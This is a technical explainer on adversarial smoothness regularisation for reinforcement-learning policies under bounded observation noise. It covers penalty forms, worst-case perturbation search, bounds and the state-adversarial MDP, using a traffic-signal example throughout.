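# Adversarial regularisation for smooth policies under observation noise, with its Stackelberg and mean-field forms

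## Policies, observation noise and smoothness

Adversarial regularisation trains a model so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Researchers developed it for classifiers and later applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards how to act. In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy here is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Neural networks can map two nearly identical observations to very different actions, which is a problem because real sensors are seldom exact.

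A traffic-light controller, for example, receives a count of the cars queuing on each approach to a crossroads and decides which approach gets green. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that a learned controller at one intersection cut delays by 11 to 31 per cent, depending on the traffic movement, compared with an optimised conventional controller. The study notes that imperfect data and sensor failures are common in real deployments, but leaves them to future work. According to *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), hardware faults, lost data and detection noise can all disrupt a learned policy because it relies on accurate traffic counts. The example here uses a milder fault than any of these, in which nine cars are waiting on the northern approach and the sensor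 reports ten.

### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, a discount factor $\gamma$ and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not change these probabilities once the current state and action are known. At the crossroads, the state is the true queue lengths, the action is which light to turn green for the next few seconds, and the reward can be minus the number of cars waiting.

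The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so a controller with that setting plans over roughly 100 steps, and the damage from an error that recurs at every step accumulates over about the same period.

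Two functions summarise how well a policy $\pi$ does. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and then follows $\pi$. The difference in $Q$ between two actions is the expected return lost by taking the worse one once. If $Q$ is −50 for giving green to the north–south road and −51 for the east–west road, choosing east–west once lowers the expected return by one. An abrupt change of action therefore loses little return when the two actions have nearly equal values.

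### What noise changes

Sensor error changes what the agent observes but not the true state. If the sensor counts ten waiting cars when there are nine, the policy chooses its action based on ten, but the next state and the reward depend on the nine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. They distinguish this problem from a changed environment, such as a robot whose limbs are heavier than in training, where the dynamics differ but the observations may be perfect.

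Some limit on the error is necessary, since no policy can use a reading that might be anything at all. Write the observation as $s + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, and allow every $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation radius. Size can mean several things, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

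An $\ell_\infty$ bound limits each sensor's error separately, while an $\ell_2$ bound limits the combined error, so a large error in one sensor leaves less room for errors in the others. Suppose two queue counts are each one car too high and $\varepsilon = 1$. The $\ell_\infty$ bound allows this because the largest single error is 1, but the $\ell_2$ bound forbids it because the combined size is about 1.41. If sixteen sensors each miscount by one, the $\ell_\infty$ size is still 1, but the $\ell_2$ size is 4. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on the norm and the number of inputs. An observation that mixes car counts with speeds also needs rescaling before a single radius makes sense for both, because their units differ.

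### Worst case and random noise

An older way to handle inexact observations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the model the probability of each observation given the true state. An engineer who knows that the sensor counts one car too many a tenth of the time can include that error rate in the model, and the ideal agent then combines successive readings into a running estimate of the true queue. When the noise probabilities are known, a POMDP uses more information than a limit on the noise's size. But the exact solution is very hard to compute, and Murphy calls it "wildly intractable" even when the full model is available.

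Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, object that a POMDP requires the noise distribution in advance and handles only errors that are independent from one step to the next. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the state can be enlarged to include the cause of correlated errors, such as a detector that sticks at one car too many all afternoon. But the modeller must then know how often detectors stick and for how long. A worst-case treatment requires only $\varepsilon$, the limit on the error. It covers every error within that limit, including errors that depend on the state and errors an attacker has chosen to do the most harm. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed probability for each observation cannot express a worst case.

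Random noise is also a poor stand-in for the worst case when there are many inputs. If an output is a weighted sum of 100 readings, the worst perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ length points along the vector of weights. A random perturbation of the same length typically moves the output only $1/\sqrt{100}$, or a tenth, as much. A policy can therefore pass many random tests without any of them coming near the worst direction. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that smoothing a real network with random noise often leaves the classifier particularly vulnerable in one specific direction.

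In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) trained small networks on two artificial problems, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. They penalised the change in output under either the worst perturbation of a given length or a random one of the same length. Random perturbations gave a sensible boundary between the classes on only one problem, while worst-case perturbations gave one on both, with much lower average test error over 50 repetitions.

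Those are toy problems, and guarding against the worst case has drawbacks. The errors of sixteen real sensors will rarely combine in the most harmful way. A bigger problem is that a policy that uses only the current reading cannot distinguish a false tenth car from a real one, so damping its response to the false car also damps its response to the real one.

### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on how sharply a function responds. For a function $f$ it is the smallest $L$ such that

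$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

or, put differently, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A small $L$ means a smooth function.

Suppose the controller outputs a green time in seconds for a queue of $q$ cars. The policy $20 + 2q$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and miscounting nine cars as ten lengthens the green from 38 seconds to 40. Another policy gives 20 seconds for nine cars or fewer and 60 seconds for ten or more, with a straight line in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 40, and the same miscount triples the green from 20 seconds to 60. A policy that jumped from 20 to 60 at a single point would have no finite Lipschitz constant.

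The global Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest part of the policy, so it can overstate how much the policy reacts to noise at a particular state. The local Lipschitz constant at $s$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change between $s$ and the points within $\varepsilon$ of it. For the second policy with $\varepsilon = 1$, it is 0 at a queue of five cars, where an error of at most one car does not change the output, and 40 at a queue of nine. Adversarial regularisation acts locally by penalising the largest change in output within $\varepsilon$ of the states that come up in training, so a network may stay steep elsewhere.

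For a policy that outputs probabilities, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures the change in output by summing the absolute differences between the action probabilities. If one extra car raises the probability of a north–south green from 0.6 to 0.8, the probability of an east–west green falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The differences sum to 0.4, so $L$ must be at least 0.4 per car.

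### Distances between outputs

Half of that sum is the total variation distance, 0.2 in the example. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it is the natural unit for statements about lost reward. For most distributions, however, it is hard to compute, and training code usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

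With $P = (0.6, 0.4)$ for the true queue and $Q = (0.8, 0.2)$ for the false one, the divergence is 0.105 in natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes it to 0.092. Shen and colleagues remove this asymmetry by averaging the two directions, which they call Jeffrey's divergence. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds the two directions without halving the sum, and the extra factor of two is absorbed into the penalty's training weight.

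Total variation and KL divergence are linked. Zhang and colleagues use the inequality

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)},$$

which here gives a ceiling of 0.229 on a true distance of 0.2. A penalty that keeps the KL divergence small therefore keeps the total variation small too.

A deterministic policy outputs one action, so the squared distance between actions replaces the divergence. This distance is 4 for green times of 38 and 40 seconds and 1,600 for 20 and 60 seconds, so squaring makes large jumps count far more heavily. If a policy adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$ to its chosen action, the KL divergence between two of its output distributions equals the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$.

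### Teams of agents

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent receives only a local observation and all agents share one reward (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In a city's traffic network, each light has its own queue counts, and the shared reward might be minus the total delay. The agents' choices together form the joint action, which determines the next state. Twenty lights with two settings each have over a million joint actions, which is one reason a single central controller scales badly. The most common arrangement is centralised training for decentralised execution, in which the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions during training, typically in a simulator, and each agent afterwards acts on its own information. Sensor errors spread in such a team because a light that miscounts its queue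 sends the wrong number of cars to its neighbours, which changes their actual queues.

### Where the method came from

Jiang and colleagues trace the basic question to robust statistics, where researchers began in the 1960s to study how far an estimate moves when one data point shifts slightly. For neural networks, the immediate forerunner was adversarial training, which perturbs an input in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and so requires that label. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues replaced the label with the network's own output on the clean input, and looked for the perturbation that moved the output furthest from it. They called the method virtual adversarial training. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) explains that it is "virtual" because the network being trained assigns the labels itself. The method can therefore use unlabelled images,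 and it also suits reinforcement learning, where nobody supplies a correct action for each state.

SMART applied the penalty to fine-tuning language models in 2019. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so Jiang and colleagues perturbed the vectors that represent them in the network. They wanted to stop large models from overfitting small datasets. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent, though the method also included a second technique that kept each update small.

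Two groups applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2020, for different reasons. Shen and colleagues, whose paper shared two authors with SMART, wanted agents that learn from less experience. They argued that a good policy should respond smoothly where the environment does, and that ruling out jagged policies shortens the search. They found that their method, SR²L, also made policies more resistant to sensor error. Zhang and colleagues set out to achieve that resistance. They built a formal model of an agent whose observations are perturbed, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), and derived a similar penalty from it.

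*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) returned to language tasks and introduced a new training procedure, SALT. SALT treats the model's parameters as the leader and the perturbation as the follower, so training can account for how the perturbation changes in response to the parameters. In 2023, Bukharin and colleagues combined these approaches in ERNIE, a method for teams of agents. ERNIE applies the penalty to every agent's policy, uses the same leader-and-follower training, and has a version for large populations. One of its tests used a two-by-two grid of traffic lights with noisy observations.

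## The penalty on worst-case changes in a policy's output

SR²L, the SA-MDP methods and ERNIE all add a version of the same term to the training loss. Let $o$ be the observation that an exact sensor would deliver. The smoothness penalty at $o$ is the largest divergence between the policy's output there and its output at any observation within the perturbation radius:

$$R(o;\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\,\pi_\theta(o)\big).$$

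For a single agent, the training problem of Bukharin and colleagues reduces to

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[R(o;\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, which falls as the expected return rises, and the average is over the observations the policy receives when it acts.

With $\varepsilon$ equal to one car and squared distance as the divergence, the traffic controller from the previous section that gives $20 + 2q$ seconds of green has a penalty of 4 at every queue length. The controller that climbs from 20 to 60 seconds between nine and ten cars has a penalty of 0 at a queue of five and 1,600 at a queue of nine. If a quarter of the observed queues are nine cars long and the rest are five, the average penalty is 4 for the first controller and 400 for the second.

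The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much return can be traded for smoothness. Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ is minus the expected return, and a smoother policy has 2 units less return but an average penalty 0.1 lower. The smoother policy has the lower total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 20. No single value suits every task, because rewards and divergences come on different scales. Zhang and colleagues searched values between 0.003 and 1 for one learning algorithm, and between 30 and 1,000 for another on most of its tasks.

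Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust $\lambda$ during training instead. They maximise clean reward on the condition that reward under the worst attack stays above a floor. The usual method for such problems, Lagrangian relaxation, attaches a multiplier to the condition, raises it while the policy violates the condition, and lowers it once the policy meets the condition. A fixed $\lambda$ is the special case in which the multiplier stays constant. The user still has to choose the floor, but it is in units of reward and so is easier to interpret than $\lambda$. One version avoids that choice by using the current policy's reward under attack as the floor, so that no update should lower that reward.

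### Forms for different policies and critics

The divergence $D$ depends on what the network outputs. For policies that output probabilities, Shen and colleagues use Jeffrey's divergence and Zhang and colleagues use KL divergence in one direction. The two coincide for a Gaussian policy whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the same at both observations. With $\Delta\mu$ for the change in the mean action, both equal

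$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

The divergence is proportional to the squared change in the policy's mean, measured in standard deviations. If a perturbation lengthens the mean green time by 2 seconds, the divergence is 2 when the policy's standard deviation is 1 second and 0.5 when it is 2 seconds.

SR²L's main algorithm builds on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which already limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at the same observation, so that no single update changes behaviour too much. The smoothness penalty instead measures the divergence between one policy's outputs at two observations. A policy can therefore satisfy TRPO's limit at every update and still be no smoother at the end of training than at the start.

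Deterministic policies come up in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains an actor network that outputs an action and a critic network that estimates $Q$. Shen and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the actor's two actions. Zhang and colleagues penalise the plain distance, which they derive from total variation. Total variation is useless for deterministic policies as they stand, since two actions that differ at all count as completely different. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to both actions makes the distributions overlap, and for small changes the total variation is then proportional to the distance divided by $\sigma$. (Their constant, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, is twice the correct one for total variation as defined in the previous section, but $\lambda$ absorbs the factor.)

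Squaring the distance gives large jumps more weight in training. A 40-second jump counts 400 times as much as a 2-second one under the squared distance, but 20 times as much under the plain distance. The gradient of the squared distance also shrinks with the jump, so the penalty does less and less to smooth the policy further, whereas the gradient of the plain distance stays the same size until the jump is gone.

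Shen and colleagues also tried the penalty on the critic, with the action held fixed:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(Q(o+\delta,a)-Q(o,a)\big)^2.$$

The actor learns by following the critic's slope, so a smoother critic tends to produce a smoother actor, but the actor can still change abruptly when the critic barely changes. Suppose north–south green has a value of −50.0 and east–west green −50.1 when nine cars wait, and the values swap at ten. Each value changes by only 0.1, but the better light switches. Choosing the wrong light would lower the return by only 0.1, so there is little reason to prevent the switch. A penalty on the policy itself would treat this switch the same as one that lowered the return far more.

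A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate actor. It outputs a value for every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. The total variation between two such choices is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes, which leaves no slope for gradient descent to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a hinge loss:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(o+\delta,a)-Q(o+\delta,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\},$$

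where $a^*$ is the top action at the true observation and $c$ is a small positive constant. Suppose $a^*$ is north–south green, and the worst miscount gives it a value of −50.6 against −50.4 for east–west. The policy would switch, and the penalty is 0.2. If training raises the north–south value at the worst miscount to −50.2 and lowers the east–west value to −51.0, the difference becomes −0.8. With $c = 0.5$ the loss stops at −0.5 and its gradient disappears, since the top action already has a comfortable lead. The network's own choice serves as the correct answer here, as it does in virtual adversarial training, so the penalty protects a bad choice as firmly as a good one.

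### The link to smoothness

For small perturbations, the penalty on a Gaussian policy is proportional to the square of its local Lipschitz constant. Let the policy have mean action $\mu(o)$ and a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ in each action dimension. A small $\delta$ changes the mean by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of each action component with respect to each input. Substituting this into the Gaussian formula gives

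$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\|J\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Write $\|J\|$ for the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector. The length of $J\delta$ is then at most $\varepsilon\|J\|$, and some perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ reaches that limit, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\|J\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The local Lipschitz constant tends to $\|J\|$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Halving it cuts the penalty to a quarter.

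The approximation is exact for a linear policy. Let the mean action be $Wo$ with $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$, which triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The worst perturbation changes only the first input and moves the mean by 0.3, which gives a KL divergence of $0.3^2/(2 \times 0.25) = 0.18$. The same error in the second input gives 0.02. Perturbations of length 0.1 in random directions give an average divergence of 0.10.

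With $d$ inputs, the average over random directions is $\varepsilon^2\|J\|_F^2/(2\sigma^2 d)$, where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of $J$. An input that the policy ignores adds nothing to that sum but still increases $d$. The average can therefore fall far below the worst case as inputs accumulate:

| Diagonal entries of $W$ | Inputs | Worst KL | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
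| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 3 and ninety-nine 1s | 100 | 0.18 | 0.022 |
| 3, 1 and ninety-eight 0s | 100 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| one hundred 3s | 100 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Dimension alone does not cause the gap, as the last row shows. The gap needs many inputs of which only a few matter much.

The two penalties also act on different parts of the policy. In the linear example, the worst-case penalty acts only on the entry of 3 until it falls to the level of the next largest. A random-direction penalty acts on every entry at once, but its effect on the largest is $d$ times weaker. With 100 inputs, $\lambda$ would have to be 100 times larger to damp the sensitive input equally, and the harmless inputs would then be penalised much more than under the worst-case penalty.

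The worst-case KL also depends on the shape of the allowed region. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, both inputs can be wrong by 0.1 at once, and the worst KL for the two-input policy rises from 0.18 to 0.20. Zhang and colleagues use this limit in their experiments, and Shen and colleagues use it when testing trained policies.

For larger radii, the penalty can measure changes in the policy's output that the Jacobian misses. Suppose the steep traffic controller receives an averaged queue of 8.5 cars. The policy is flat there, so its Jacobian is zero, and a method that penalises only the derivative at that point would miss the nearby slope. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the reading could be 9.5, which would raise the green time from 20 to 40 seconds, so the penalty is 400.

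### What a low penalty can hide

The penalty acts only near observations seen in training, so a traffic controller trained on weekday flows can still respond sharply to small changes in the observed queues after a football match. Sensor errors add to this problem because they can cause wrong actions that lead to states the policy would otherwise never reach.

Averaging also understates sharp changes in the policy's output that occur at only a few observations. A KL divergence of 0.18 at one observation in a hundred, with zero at the rest, adds only 0.0018 to the average. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on lost reward, which the next section explains, uses the maximum over all states. In the penalty, they replaced the maximum with a sum over sampled states because a sum is easier to optimise. Andam and colleagues later proved a version of the theorem for the average, so the practical penalty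 now has its own justification.

A further limitation is that the penalty measures how much the action changes, not the consequences of the change. Switching the lights at a crossroads with two equally long queues has almost no effect, but the same change in probabilities can mean a crash for a car beside a wall. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes a method called WocaR-RL that corrects for this by multiplying the penalty at each state by the gap between the state's value and the value of the worst action there. Smoothing then concentrates where a mistake would do the most harm. The paper also points out that the standard penalty treats each state separately and ignores how errors add up over a run of steps.

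A policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which an adversary can make any state look like any other. The best policy without an adversary earns a return of 100 from every state, but 0 under attack. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every state earns 50 with or without the attack, so it is fully robust but loses half the clean return. Only the reward term in the loss discourages such policies, so too large a $\lambda$ produces a policy that is smooth because it barely responds to its observations.

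A Gaussian policy can also lower the penalty without becoming smoother, by raising $\sigma$. In SR²L's version for TRPO, $\sigma$ is learnable, and the penalty is the squared change in the mean divided by $\sigma^2$. Doubling $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 1 in the linear example cuts the worst KL from 0.18 to 0.045, but $W$ stays the same and the mean action still moves by 0.3. Noisier actions usually lower the return, which limits how far training raises $\sigma$, but the loss does not distinguish a smaller change in the mean from a larger $\sigma$. If the deployed policy uses only its mean action, the extra noise disappears and the sensitivity remains. Two simple remedies are to treat $\sigma$ as a constant when differentiating the penalty, or to penalise the squared change in the mean directly.

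### The search for the worst perturbation

The linear example has an exact answer, but for a neural network the inner maximisation has no formula. The divergence can have many separate peaks within the allowed region. Shen and colleagues search for a good perturbation with projected gradient ascent. One iteration of their algorithm for TRPO goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the observations and actions. Their experiments used 1,000 environment steps per iteration.
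2. Estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much better it was than the policy's average behaviour in that state.
3. For each recorded observation $o_t$, draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$.
4. Take a step uphill, $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta D(\pi_\theta(o_t), \pi_\theta(o_t+\delta))$, with step size $\eta = 0.2\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ has left the allowed region, move it back to the nearest allowed point. Do this ten times.
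5. Add the final perturbation to the observation to get $\tilde o_t = o_t + \delta$.
6. Update $\theta$ to make actions with high advantage more likely and to reduce $\lambda$ times the divergence between the outputs at $o_t$ and $\tilde o_t$.

The last step treats the perturbation as a constant, although a change in $\theta$ would also change which perturbation is worst. Unrolling, which a later section covers, accounts for this dependence. The algorithm also multiplies the penalty at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an observation 100 steps into a run has 0.37 times the weight of the first.

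In SR²L, the update in step 6 can move the policy's outputs at the true and perturbed observations toward each other, since both depend on $\theta$. The penalty may therefore also change the action at the true observation. In virtual adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues hold the output at the true observation fixed, so only the perturbed output moves.

For the linear policy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ascent uses a step size of 0.02, and each step multiplies the first component of $\delta$ by 1.72 and the second by 1.08. Suppose the random start is $(0.02, 0.06)$, where the KL divergence is 0.014. The perturbation first leaves the allowed region on the third step, and after projection the divergence is 0.123. The divergence reaches 0.175 after six steps and 0.180, the true maximum to three decimals, after ten.

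The same procedure fails for very small radii because the step size shrinks with $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, each step lengthens the first component by only 0.7 per cent, and ten steps by about 7 per cent. Shen and colleagues searched over radii as small as 0.00001. If the code follows the published algorithm, the perturbation hardly moves from its random start at such radii, and the penalty is close to a penalty on random noise. Taking only the sign of each gradient component avoids the problem, because every step then has its full length. Zhang and colleagues do this in one of their attacks on trained policies.

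### The zero gradient at the true observation

Step 3 needs a random start because the gradient of the divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$. The divergence is never negative and is zero when the two outputs are identical, so $\delta = 0$ is a minimum. Plain gradient ascent from the true observation would not move, and the penalty would be zero for any smooth network, however steep.

In 2015, Miyato and colleagues used second derivatives to approximate the worst-case perturbation. Near $\delta = 0$, the divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $\delta$. The worst direction under an $\ell_2$ limit is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, so they used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random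 vector by $H$ and rescales it. The component along the worst direction grows fastest and soon dominates, unless the random vector is exactly perpendicular to it. The difference between two gradients approximates each product, so the full matrix never has to be computed.

For the linear policy, $H = \mathrm{diag}(36, 4)$. Starting from a direction halfway between the two inputs gives a KL divergence of 0.10, and a single power iteration raises it to 0.178, against a maximum of 0.18. Consistent with this, Miyato and colleagues later found that one iteration was enough for good results on several image benchmarks. Power iteration is less effective when the two largest eigenvalues are close, but this matters little because the two directions are then almost equally harmful. Its main weakness is that it relies on the shape of the divergence near $\delta = 0$, so it can miss a steep slope further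 out.

Zhang and colleagues start at the true observation and add random noise to every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta D + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, $\beta$ controls its strength, and "proj" returns $\delta$ to the allowed region. The noise moves the search off the flat starting point and can carry it out of shallow local peaks. The method is still used in *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, which includes an algorithm that combines this penalty with a trained adversary.

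### Lower and upper bounds

Any perturbation that a search finds gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, since a worse one may exist elsewhere. For example, when the steep traffic controller faces a queue of 8.5 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the reading can lie between 7.5 and 9.5, and the policy is flat up to 9. Three-quarters of random starts fall on the flat part, where the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent from there returns a penalty of 0 instead of 400. Four independent starts would all miss the slope about 32 per cent of the time. Training can therefore lower the computed penalty while the true one stays high, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap can be large.

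Convex relaxation instead gives an upper bound on the worst-case change in the policy's output. A network alternates linear layers with simple nonlinear functions, and the nonlinear functions make the exact maximum hard to find. The relaxation replaces each nonlinear function with a convex region that contains its graph. This allows every combination of values that the real network can produce, along with some that it cannot, so the maximum over the larger set is at least the true maximum. The bound is a function of $\theta$, so gradient descent can reduce it. No perturbation within $\varepsilon$ can change the output at an observation by more than the bound there.

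Interval bound propagation, the relaxation that needs the least compute, calculates a lowest and highest value for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose two hidden units both equal the input, and the output is twice the first minus the second. The output then also equals the input, so an input between 0.9 and 1.1 gives an output in the same range. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, so it combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and gives a range from 0.7 to 1.3. The bound on the change is three times too large, and nine times too large after squaring. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, and training then suppresses changes that no perturbation could cause.

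Tighter relaxations track how the units depend on the same input, but they take longer to compute. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tightest can be orders of magnitude slower than running the network once. They combined intervals with a tighter method that takes a few times as much computation as running the network once. On Atari games, training took about 15 hours without a penalty, 40 hours with a gradient search and 50 hours with convex relaxation. The overhead is smaller for simulated robots because the networks are small and the simulator takes up most of the time.

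Convex relaxation, which gives a guaranteed bound, produced the more robust policy in some tasks but not others. Zhang and colleagues trained three simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO, and found that all three earned more reward under the strongest attack with Langevin search than with convex relaxation. The humanoid robot earned 6,074 with Langevin search and 4,690 with convex relaxation, though results varied widely between episodes. On four Atari games, convex relaxation did better on three and tied on the fourth, possibly because the radius was only 1/255 of the pixel range and bounds are tighter for small radii.

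Zhang and colleagues increased the radius gradually, whichever solver they used. For PPO, they raised it from zero to its final value over the first three-quarters of training. For DDPG, they trained without the penalty for the first million of two million steps. This kind of schedule lets the policy learn something useful before the penalty reaches full strength, which lowers the risk that it learns to ignore its observations.

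### A network that proposes perturbations

A trained network can also replace the search. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, used one for a task in which three flying agents collect data from sensors on the ground and then travel to set destinations as fast as possible. One central policy steers all three agents. A second network receives the true state and outputs a perturbed state within the allowed region. This network is trained to increase the divergence between the policy's outputs for the two states, while the policy is trained to reduce it. Wu and colleagues attribute this design to SR²L, although SR²L used gradient ascent rather than a trained network.

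Once trained, such a network needs a single pass instead of ten steps of gradient ascent, and what it learns at one state can help at similar ones. But it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case change, and it has to adapt to a policy that changes at every update. The policy in this task learns a separate $\sigma$ for each state but uses only its mean action when tested. If the penalty compares full distributions, training could again lower it by increasing $\sigma$, which adds noise that is absent during testing.

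The measured benefit was small. Without noise, the smoothed policy finished in 18.15 time units and the ordinary one in 18.08. With random errors of up to 0.05, the times were 18.33 and 18.68, and with adversarial errors of the same size they were 18.84 and 19.76. The standard deviations in the adversarial test were 1.12 and 2.85, both larger than the difference between the averages. The adversarial errors came from the trained perturbation networks, so the test would have missed any worse errors that those networks did not produce.

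## What a smooth policy guarantees about reward

The smoothness penalty measures how much a policy's output changes, but not how much that change reduces return. Zhang and colleagues built the SA-MDP to study that reduction, and Bukharin and colleagues later proved several theorems that link smoothness to return.

### The state-adversarial decision process

An SA-MDP is a Markov decision process with an adversary that chooses what the agent observes. When the true state is $s$, the adversary picks an observation from a set $B(s)$. For a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, this set contains every point within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The adversary always shows the same observation for the same state and cannot alter the true state.

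Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process of its own. Its actions are the observations it can show, and its reward is minus the agent's reward. A strongest adversary therefore exists, and it gains nothing from choosing at random. The agent's value against it, $\tilde V$, satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

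Zhang and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any guess at $\tilde V$ multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to the true values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds reduce the error to at most 1 per cent of its starting size. For a small task with a known model, this gives a policy's exact reward under attack, though finding the best policy is harder.

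### A task in which no policy is best

The three-state example from the previous section shows why. In state 1, the agent earns 1 for moving on and 0 for staying. In states 2 and 3, these rewards are reversed. Moving on leads from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. The adversary can make any state look like any other. The table gives the return from each starting state under the strongest attack, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Zhang and colleagues calculated the first four rows, and the last follows from the same equations.

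| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move on with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 in every state | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The policy in the first row, the best one without an adversary, earns no reward under attack because the adversary shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The same kind of attack defeats the five other deterministic policies that stay in some states and move on in others.

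In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one from every state. Here no deterministic policy matches the coin flip from all three states. Always staying earns nothing from state 1, and always moving on earns less than 50 from each state. The coin flip isn't best from every state either, since always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3.

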